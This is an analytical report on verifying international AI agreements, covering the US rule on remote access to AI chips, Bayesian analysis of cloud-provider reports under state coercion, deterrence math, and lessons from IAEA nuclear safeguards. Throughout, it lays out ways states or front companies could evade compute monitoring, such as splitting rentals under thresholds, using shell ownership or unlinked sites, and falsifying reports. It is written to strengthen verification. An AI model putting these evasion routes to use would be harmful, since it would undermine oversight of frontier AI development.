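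The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect. The bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

The November rule restricts some rentals of computing power without a new law, by regulating the chips instead of treating the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies from the listed countries.

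The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a gap that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

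### How the November rule works

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers a data center if it provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 of those places, including China, Iran and North Korea.

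Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For H200s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers, which would draw roughly one megawatt including cooling. A data center using B200s would reach the threshold at about 330 chips.

This limit is low by the standards of frontier AI. At 34% of their peak speed, 758 H200s would complete about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is a fiftieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run, which would take them more than 12 years. A customer should therefore cross the threshold long before it rents enough chips to train a very large model.

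The threshold also measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim proposed limiting the total computing a customer uses over time. A capacity limit is simpler to apply because the operator can count the chips it has set aside for a customer without tracking every hour of use. It also catches developers that move from one provider to another, and Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record the rate of use for the same purpose.

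It is less clear whose chips count toward the total. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests adding together the chips used by all such customers at a site, but Wiley's summary refers to "an entity". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, ten Chinese companies could rent 700 H200s each at one data center without triggering the rule, even if all ten were acting for the same ministry. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how chips are counted to be important subjects in the public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

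#### Linked data centers

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule simply by spreading a customer over several buildings.

This definition suits AI training well. A customer that wanted enough H200s for a 10²⁶ run while staying under the limit at each site would need about 50 sites. Training a single model on all of them would require connecting them, and the rule would then treat them as one.

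A customer might still get some benefit from 50 unconnected sites by using each for a separate job, such as testing variants of a model, generating training data or running a finished model for users. In another form of structuring, it might rent from 50 unrelated providers and connect the machines with its own software. None of the providers would see the whole cluster, and a regulator probably would not hold them responsible for links they had not built.

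#### The knowledge standard

A company needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, a company has knowledge if it is certain of the use or aware of a high probability of it, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out.

The standard is easier for the chip vendor to meet than for the data center operator. A vendor that sells 5,000 chips to an operator in Brazil can ask whether the operator plans to serve Chinese customers. If the operator convincingly denies it and there are no warning signs, the vendor has probably done enough. The operator has less of an excuse because it signs the rental contracts with its customers.

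The rule also applies after the sale. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a license, even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale. An operator also can't avoid the license requirement by building American chips into a foreign-made server, because the rule drops the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

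Operators therefore have to know who their customers are. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". It is too early to tell how many will comply.

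The threat applies only to future sales, because Washington has no more control over delivered chips than a vendor does. It should work on a company that plans to keep growing, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs for one secret project could ignore it.

The rules also exempt recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same chips as other AI models, so a Chinese company could rent thousands of chips for a video app's recommendations and use some of them to train something else. The operator would have to rely on the kind of workload classifier that Heim and colleagues treated with caution to tell the two uses apart.

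### What a screener outside China can do better

The Chinese military might try to rent chips in Malaysia through a front company. The January rule would not cover this, because it applies only to chips in China. Under the November rule, an operator in Malaysia has to identify its large customers and apply for a US license if they are Chinese. Screening works best in this situation, because the customer's government can't easily give orders to the operator or to the US officials who review the application.

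The operator also has more to lose by lying for a Chinese customer, because it may never get another advanced chip if Washington finds out. Under the January rule, a Chinese buyer that lies also risks losing its supply, but it has to weigh that against how its own government could punish it for telling the truth.

The November rule helps much less if a Chinese cloud provider runs the data center in Malaysia, because Beijing can still give orders to the provider's headquarters. An agreement with the same design would do better to treat reports from the violator's own companies as weak evidence, wherever the machines are.

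Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia totaled $12 billion.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave a timeline in a joint statement, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports:

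- The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024.
- It asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to run it.
- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. The authorities' suspicions remain unproven.

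Encouragingly, American agents got into the building because Singapore helped them, which would have been much harder in China. But the joint statement does not credit Megaspeed's suppliers with raising the alarm. By its account, Nvidia stopped selling to the company only after the government had been investigating for some time and had asked for records. Whatever the truth about the chips, a vendor is poorly placed to screen a customer that buys billions of dollars' worth of its products.

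### What the November rule leaves open

#### A host government that helps

The outcome in Singapore depended on a cooperative host government. A host that wanted the secret work to continue could refuse to let American agents in, warn the customer, or tell the operator to describe the customer as a local company. The host might be doing China a favor, sharing in the project, or protecting a lucrative industry.

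The rule accounts for this by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exports are reported monthly. Stan notes that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or additions to the Entity List.

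These penalties could work well against a small country that depends on trade with the United States. They would be less effective against a large country that could retaliate, and Washington might hesitate to use them on a close ally. They also can be used only after someone discovers the evasion. If the host and the operator are both lying, someone has to discover it by means other than the operator's screening.

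Washington may also choose to delay enforcement. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and added that he understood both sides. Holding back may have been a reasonable diplomatic judgment, but a foreign verifier can't treat the absence of American penalties as a sign that a data center is following the rules, because the US government might know about a violation and have decided to keep quiet during trade talks.

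#### False ownership

The rule applies to customers according to where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered, so a state trying to evade it would set up a customer that appears to be based elsewhere.

A Chinese company can't avoid the threshold simply by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai, because the rule goes by where the parent company is headquartered. The rule also requires a license when a data center provides computing power "for" a listed company, not only "to" one, so it should cover many deals made through resellers.

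A company with no Chinese parent on paper is harder to screen. A businessman in Dubai could own all its shares while a Chinese state agency paid its bills and chose its projects through a private contract. An operator that checked the company register would find nothing wrong. The operator is also instructed to look for indirect control, but a commercial data center doesn't have an intelligence agency's means of finding it. Balding and Clarke could not establish who ultimately controls Huawei, one of the most closely studied companies in the world, so a data center's sales team is unlikely to establish who controls a six-month-old shell company.

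Large orders are somewhat easier for the operator to screen. A new company with no products is suspicious if it asks for 5,000 chips, whoever owns it. But a government could build a more plausible front over several years, or use a real company that already rents a lot of computing power.

#### Chips and customers outside the rule

The rule covers chips that fall under US export law. This includes many made abroad, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the US claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories produce with American technology.

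In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Huawei had probably made several of its Ascend AI chips in breach of US rules, and that companies using them anywhere in the world risked penalties. A data center operator in a third country might heed the warning if it also wanted to buy from Nvidia, but Washington has no practical way to enforce it in China. A cluster of Huawei chips in a Chinese government building involves no American vendor and no foreign operator, so neither rule gives anyone a reason to screen its users.

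The November rule is meant to slow the supply of such chips at the factory. US rules presume that advanced logic chips are intended for data centers, and therefore need a license, unless the manufacturer or packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule gives these companies fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer isn't on an approved list. This may stop a Chinese designer from using a front company to order chips in Taiwan, but it has little effect on factories in China.

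The rule also leaves out customers from most of the world, because its threshold applies only to companies from countries under US arms embargoes. A British, Israeli or American agency could rent 60,000 chips in Thailand without triggering it. The rule also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad. These limits are natural for a law meant to protect American interests, but an AI agreement that borrowed the design would have to apply the threshold to every large customer, including agencies of the state that licenses the chips, and send the reports to someone other than that state's commerce department.

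## What a provider's clean report is worth when the state is the suspect

A clean report from a cloud provider lists its biggest customers and flags nothing suspicious. It may mean that nobody is breaking the agreement, that the provider missed a violation, or that a government told it to keep quiet. How likely the last explanation is depends on who can give the provider orders and what it can do about them.

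| Case | Who gives the order | Can the provider refuse? | Can it tell a verifier? | Can another government see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese provider in China | Security agencies, the army or the Party | It has no clear right to, but it can bargain | Not if the work counts as intelligence or a secret | Only through spying or agreed inspections |
| American provider in the United States | A federal agency, by contract or under the Defense Production Act | It can decline a contract or challenge an order in court | Only if the work is unclassified | Only through spying or agreed inspections |
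| American provider in Britain | The Home Secretary | It can ask for a review and go to a tribunal | Only with the Home Secretary's permission | Washington might, if Britain lets the company talk |
| American provider in Australia | Agency heads or the attorney-general | Only on limited grounds | No, but its duty to help conceal an operation excludes false statements | Washington might, through headquarters |
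| Google or Amazon in Israel | The Israeli government, as customer and host | Reportedly not, under the Nimbus contract | Unclear, and it reportedly has to warn Israel when a foreign government gets its data | Washington can demand records, but Israel might find out |
| Chinese buyer of licensed American chips | Security agencies, the army or the Party | It has no clear right to, but it can bargain | Not if the work counts as intelligence or a secret | Washington has a record of the sale but can't easily see the use |
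| Data center in Malaysia with a Chinese front company as a customer | Beijing can direct the customer but not the operator | Yes | Yes | Malaysia and the United States can, if they want to |

Laws and contracts leave these options open, but providers often have less freedom in practice because they want government business and have local staff to protect. Only the operator in Malaysia can refuse and report without defying a government that has power over it, as long as Malaysia isn't helping to hide the work.

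### What silence proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a violation after a provider has stayed silent:

P(violation, given silence) = P(violation) × P(silence if violation) ÷ [P(violation) × P(silence if violation) + P(compliance) × P(silence if compliance)]

The probabilities that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often providers miss or hide violations. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that someone in a country is carrying out a forbidden training run. If everyone is complying, the provider stays silent 95% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 5%. If a company is breaking the rules without its government's backing, the provider misses it and stays silent 30% of the time. After a clean report, the probability of a violation is:

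(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

The clean report has cut the verifier's estimated probability of a violation by about two-thirds. But if the violator is a state that always controls the provider, it can make the provider's reports look just as they would if everyone were complying, including the occasional false alarm about an ordinary customer. A clean report is then 95% likely whether or not there is a violation, so the probability of a violation stays at the initial 10%. If the state suppressed every alarm instead, a clean report would raise the probability slightly, to 10.5%.

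In an intermediate case, where a violating state controls the provider half the time, the chance of silence during a violation is the average of 95% and 30%, or 62.5%. A clean report then lowers the probability of a violation to about 6.8%.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains that failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the evidence would be more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The absence of bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there always covers the tracks up.

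Stephens adds that a clean report is evidence only if somebody looked. The 2024 US proposal for customer checks is "effectively dead", according to Lawfare, so an American provider's silence may only mean that nobody required it to check its customers.

More reports from the same provider don't solve the problem. If the provider is independent and each report gives it a new chance to notice the run, two clean reports lower the probability of a violation to 1.1% and three lower it below 0.4%. But if there is an even chance that a violating state controls the provider throughout, the probability never falls below about 5.3%, because a controlled provider would have filed the same clean reports. The limit is the same even for a provider that would catch every violation if left alone. A verifier therefore gains little from better screening unless it can also learn how much control the state has.

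That is difficult to find out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to covert projects. A verifier could use stings to measure how often a provider misses a suspicious customer, but it could not convincingly pose as the provider's own government. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote a thought experiment about suppliers of 5G telecoms equipment, in which the participants asked what they could do with powers like those in China's 2017 Intelligence Law and concluded that "no one would know". This is a judgment about another industry, but it supports treating full state control of a provider as a realistic case.

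The result also depends on the starting probability of a violation. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* describes a similar Bayesian framework for arms control, which starts from an assumed level of prior trust. Rivals may trust each other so little that they start from a 50% chance of a violation. A clean report from an independent provider would still leave a 24% chance, so two governments with different starting probabilities could read the same report and disagree about whether to ask for an inspection.

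### Why an alarm still counts

A government has good reason to suppress a report about its own secret program and very little reason to invent one. A provider that accuses its own government risks its contracts, its license and perhaps its employees' freedom, so it is unlikely to do so on weak evidence. False alarms should therefore be much rarer about the government than about ordinary customers.

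Suppose the provider would report a real state violation only 10% of the time, and would wrongly accuse a complying government 0.5% of the time. With the same 10% starting probability, an accusation raises the probability of a violation to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.0100 ÷ 0.0145 ≈ 69%

Silence from the same provider lowers the probability of a violation only from 10% to 9.1%. An alarm also usually comes with details that inspectors can check, such as a building, a date or a number of chips.

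Alarms can still be wrong or dishonest. A rival government could press a foreign-owned provider to accuse its host government, or a company could try to get a competitor into trouble. An accusation is most convincing when it goes against the interests of every government that has power over the provider.

A missing report can also work as an alarm, but only if providers in complying countries almost always file on time.

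### Combining several methods

A verifier would not rely on providers alone. Suppose it has three methods, each with its own detection probability, meaning the chance that the method notices a given violation within a given time. The provider's reports have a detection probability of 0.7, satellite images and electricity data 0.3, and whistleblowers and foreign intelligence 0.4. If the methods fail independently of each other, a violator escapes only when all three miss it:

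1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.126 ≈ 0.87

If the state controls the provider, the provider's contribution drops to zero, and the other two methods together detect the violation with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58.

The state can weaken those methods too, by disguising the building and its power supply and by threatening anyone who might talk. If concealment cuts their detection probabilities to 0.15 and 0.3, the combined probability of detection is 1 − 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.41. A large drop is plausible when a government does the hiding. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat verification, and therefore think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements like power consumption.

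#### When one order defeats several methods

Multiplying the detection methods' chances of failure is valid only if the methods fail for unrelated reasons. They often do when the violator is a company, because a firm that fools its cloud provider has no influence over satellites or the local power utility. A government may control the provider, the utility and the police, and it can make them all hide the same project. The methods then tend to fail together, so the combined chance of detection is lower than the multiplication suggests.

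Suppose that half of all state violations take place under tight secrecy, where the two remaining methods have detection probabilities of only 0.05 and 0.10. In the other half, the state is careless and the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.70. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.4, but the combined result changes:

- Under tight secrecy, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145.
- Under loose secrecy, it is 1 − 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.865.
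- The average of the two is about 0.51, compared with 0.58 if the methods failed independently.

The average also overstates the chance of detection in the more worrying case. A government that carefully hides its work has a less than 15% chance of being detected, and adding another method that the same government can defeat would barely raise that chance.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that it considers largely independent, including whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Those two both depend on people who mostly live under the suspected government, so a credible threat against employees would damage both, which is a reason for caution about schemes with many layers. The paper discusses how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but the protection would have to work against the police of the country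 where the whistleblower lives.

They also point out that a violator will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. Verification has several jobs, such as checking what declared data centers are doing and finding undeclared ones, and a regime is about as strong as the job it does worst. The 0.87 figure therefore applies only to a run in a data center that all three methods cover. If the state uses a hidden building of its own, even an honest provider can't help detect the run.

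### How much detection would deter a state

A verifier would like to prevent violations as well as notice them. Let G be what a state gains from an undetected violation, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the probability of detection, and count compliance as zero. The expected result of cheating is then:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating is worthwhile only if this is above zero, so the state is better off complying when:

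p > G ÷ (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state under an arms control treaty, and *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses the same fraction for a state deciding whether to attack a coalition. If a state would lose as much as it could gain, the threshold is one-half. If it would lose twice as much, the threshold is one-third. Rearranging the formula shows how large the loss has to be at each level of detection:

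| Situation | Combined detection probability | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest provider and two other methods | 0.87 | 0.14 × G |
| State controls the provider | 0.58 | 0.72 × G |
| State controls the provider and weakens the other methods | 0.41 | 1.5 × G |

The loss needed to deter the state is about ten times larger in the bottom row than in the top row. A government that expected to lose exactly as much as it gained would comply if it controlled only the provider, but would cheat if it could also weaken the other methods.

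How much a state loses by being caught depends on how other governments react, which a verifier can't control. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness* likewise says that the effect of nuclear inspections depends partly on whether other states respond appropriately to a finding. If the state would lose nothing by being caught, the probability of detection needed to deter it is 100%, which no realistic detection system can reach.

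Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival does not answer, and 1.0 if the rival finds out and resumes the race. The gain from undetected cheating (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (L) is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. A combined detection probability of 41% would be enough to deter cheating. Gan invented the payoffs for illustration, so his example is better evidence that a moderate chance of detection can deter cheating than it is for any particular number.

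Gan also emphasizes that deterrence is different from protection. At the 32% threshold, a country that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A leader who misjudged the risk, or who wanted the technology enough to accept almost any consequence, would probably get it.

Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later, because both countries would have kept adding computing power. The chance of monitoring catching the cheating in time would fall from 32% to about 17%.

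Losing the provider's reports could hurt most by making monitoring more expensive. A provider already has billing and usage records, so its reports cost much less than sending inspectors to every large site. Gan finds that the two countries could sustain their agreement for 18.9 months at his baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost it would last 31.8 months, and at double they would not agree to it at all. Replacing providers' reports with inspections might not double the total cost, but a smaller increase could still cause an agreement with a small margin to fail.

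The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its "Plan A" scenario describes a verified pause of this kind between the United States and China. The group estimates that a covert project in that scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, so it would not be worth trying. A reader on the group's blog objected that China could join the pause, run a covert project and benefit whatever happened to the project, because the pause would slow American progress. But China would also get that slowdown by complying. The objection works only if China could keep the benefit after getting caught, so it depends on the size of L.

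False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Avenhaus shows that they also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting. If a state always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, which harm the inspector too. The inspector would then be tempted to stop, and the state would be tempted to cheat. In his solution, the inspector publicly commits to inspecting every time and to a fixed false alarm rate. An AI agreement could similarly set the number of inspections in advance instead of letting the verifier cut back after a few years without a detected violation.

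### What screening is still good for

Provider reports are worth requiring even if a state can make them worthless as evidence about itself, because the agreement also has to restrain companies, and a clean report is good evidence about them. Suppose the 10% starting probability consists of a 5% chance of a corporate violation and a 5% chance of a violation by a state that controls the provider. After a clean report, the chance of a corporate violation falls to 1.6%, while the chance of a state violation barely changes, at 5.2%. The verifier can then spend less time on companies and more on the government.

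*A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) examines the same kind of choice in how nuclear inspectors with a limited budget should look for violations that a state is helping to carry out. Against such a state, it makes sense to spend the money on methods it can't switch off.

Screening also works against states that rent computing abroad. If the Chinese military rented from an independent operator in Brazil, the operator's clean report could be almost as informative as one about a private customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of how much computing each customer has received. In the steps it describes, the cloud provider does the calculations itself, which is reasonable only if the customer is the suspect.

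A customer that one provider refuses can still split its work among other providers or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. But a state that can't rent abroad has to use machines at home, which limits it to the chips it already has or can smuggle in.

Requiring a provider to file detailed reports makes a violation somewhat harder to hide, even when the state controls the provider. Someone has to falsify the customer list, usage figures and bills every month and keep them consistent. Baker and colleagues observe that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A reporting duty increases the number of accomplices needed, so it helps other methods, such as whistleblower programs, even when the reports are false.

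### Telling a rogue company from a state program

If inspectors find a forbidden training run in a private data center, the company may have acted alone, or its government may have ordered or protected the work. Other governments could leave a rogue company to its own country's courts, but a state program might end the agreement.

Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to assign blame. A cloud provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines or territory before an international verifier does. If the provider reported the violation, suspicion falls on the customer. A provider that had the information and said nothing may be an accomplice, and so may a government that received the provider's report and did not pass it on.

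Under this test, silence from a provider under state control looks the same as silence from one colluding with its customer. The verifier can learn more by asking the government to admit inspectors and watching how it responds. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and that a government would admit inspectors promptly 80% of the time if a company had acted alone but only 20% of the time if the program belonged to the state. Prompt access then lowers the probability of a state program from 50% to 20%, and a refusal raises it to 80%.

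The verifier should ask for things that are easy for an innocent government and hard for a guilty one. Examples include sealing the data center within a day, preserving its records, letting employees speak to inspectors outside the country, and showing who paid for the computing. A promise to investigate is less useful, since a guilty government can make one just as easily. A standing policy like Britain's, of neither confirming nor denying surveillance orders, also gives no information, because the answer is the same either way. Governments would have to agree in advance not to answer the verifier's questions with such a policy.

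An innocent government may also have reasons to delay, since the same building might hold its military secrets or a company's unreleased models. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend asking for clarification first, then investigating the site, then using more intrusive methods if doubts remain. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the suspect chips be switched off during the investigation. That would stop any further training on them, but it would seriously disrupt legitimate work if the suspicion was wrong.

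The verifier's question also changes the government's position. Before the verifier asks, officials can plausibly say they knew nothing about the project. If they let it continue after seeing the evidence, they are knowingly sheltering it, and the project becomes a state violation regardless of who started it. A written deadline for the reply would make clear when the project became a state violation.

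A government could still pretend to cooperate by sacrificing the company. It might close the data center, prosecute an executive and secretly keep the model. It would then have most of what it wanted from the project, so inspectors should also trace the trained weights and watch the government delete every copy they find.

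## How nuclear inspectors check a state that controls its own operators

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for more than fifty years. The government that might build a bomb usually owns the country's reactors and enrichment plants, or can give orders to the companies that do. It also files the reports on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, requires these reports but checks them with its own measurements. This system, called "safeguards", is the most developed one for checking a state that controls its own operators, although the IAEA had to rebuild much of it after missing a large secret program in Iraq.

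### The state's accounts and the inspectors' measurements

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement. The standard text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Its safeguards are meant to detect in time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to show what the state did with missing material.

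The state itself must record all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each part of a plant, keep the records for at least five years, and report changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The IAEA then has to verify these accounts through "independent measurements and observations". Inspectors can compare the reports with the plant's own records, obtain duplicate samples, and check that instruments are accurate. If the arrangements for the plant allow it, they can also install their own instruments and cameras and put seals on containers. If a seal is still intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again.

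Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice at most others, but they can make some routine visits unannounced. The number of visits under the nuclear agreement depends partly on how independent a plant's operators are of the state's accounting system. Inspectors under an AI agreement could use a similar test and more often visit data centers whose provider takes orders from the host state.

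The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else. Inspectors have traditionally set their detection goals with these times in mind:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Traditional detection goal |
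|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
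| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals are not especially strict. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished components weeks before the next one. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also thinks the quantities are too large. Its paper *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the group's proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

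### A material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the total with the books:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + receipts − shipments − final inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 310 kg left, but the state has secretly removed 8 kg. The table shows the accounts kept honestly and two ways the state could hide the loss.

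| Kilograms of plutonium | Honest accounts | State exaggerates shipments | State fakes the final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inventory | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Receipts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Shipments | 190 | 198 | 190 |
| Expected inventory | 310 | 302 | 310 |
| Final inventory | 302 | 302 | 310 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of false accounts balance, so an inspector who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The IAEA can catch the exaggerated shipments by comparing them with the receiving plant's reports, and the fake inventory by measuring the containers itself. A determined state would try to defeat these checks too. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes replacing the missing material with dummy items and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A state could likewise borrow AI chips from another data center, unless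 inspectors counted several sites at once or recorded serial numbers.

Measurement error limits what accounting can detect. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly because a state could hide a bomb's worth of material inside that error.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

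Iraq had a safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a secret nuclear weapons program for more than ten years. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimates that the program would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. The institute also reports that the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared.

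Goldschmidt and Dalton (2012) explain in *Good News From Iraq* that inspectors at the time could judge whether a state's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. Iraq's secret weapons program was closer to its declared work than they suggest when they describe the two as totally separate. A speaker in a training course from PNNL, a US government laboratory, says that every part of the weapons program began at Tuwaitha, the one declared site. Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 give access only to agreed "strategic points", so inspectors could visit Tuwaitha regularly without seeing what happened in other buildings there.

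After invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash plan to make one or two bombs from highly enriched uranium that was under safeguards. The IAEA knew about this material, but that knowledge would have helped only if inspectors had returned before Iraq finished.

After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice. Iraq accepted the detailed rules only under heavy pressure, including an implied threat of further military action. An inspector quoted in PNNL's training material doubts that any country would agree to such rights in an ordinary treaty.

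IAEA members spent six years negotiating a weaker arrangement that states might accept in peacetime, and the IAEA's board approved it as the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare far more, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can ask to take environmental samples at places the state never declared. If they find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

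But the protocol is voluntary. Goldschmidt and Dalton counted 119 states with a protocol in force in 2012. Iran and Syria, which the IAEA's board had already found in breach of their safeguards agreements, were not among them, and many observers suspected that both had something to hide. Egypt also refused, saying it would not join until Israel joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because a state may have political reasons to stay out, its refusal to join is weaker evidence that it has something to hide than breaking a commitment to let inspectors in.

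### Kalaye Electric

According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005), Iran said the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges there with uranium, and Iran would have had to declare such tests.

In 2003 the IAEA sent its board a series of reports, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The IAEA's June report describes the early refusals, the IAEA's August report describes the changes to the building, and the IAEA's November report gives the test results and Iran's admission:

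- In February, the IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take samples. Iran declined, saying that it would have to allow this only under an Additional Protocol.
- In March, Iran let inspectors into part of the site. Officials said they had no keys to one of the buildings.
- In May, inspectors saw the whole workshop but could not take samples. Iran refused sampling again in July.
- In August, Iran allowed sampling. Inspectors noticed "considerable modification of the premises", which Iran said was part of turning a storage building into a laboratory.
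- In September, the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.
- In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran had removed equipment and moved internal walls, but microscopic uranium particles remained. Iran said the highly enriched particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence mostly supported this. But Iran had also falsely denied testing centrifuges with uranium.

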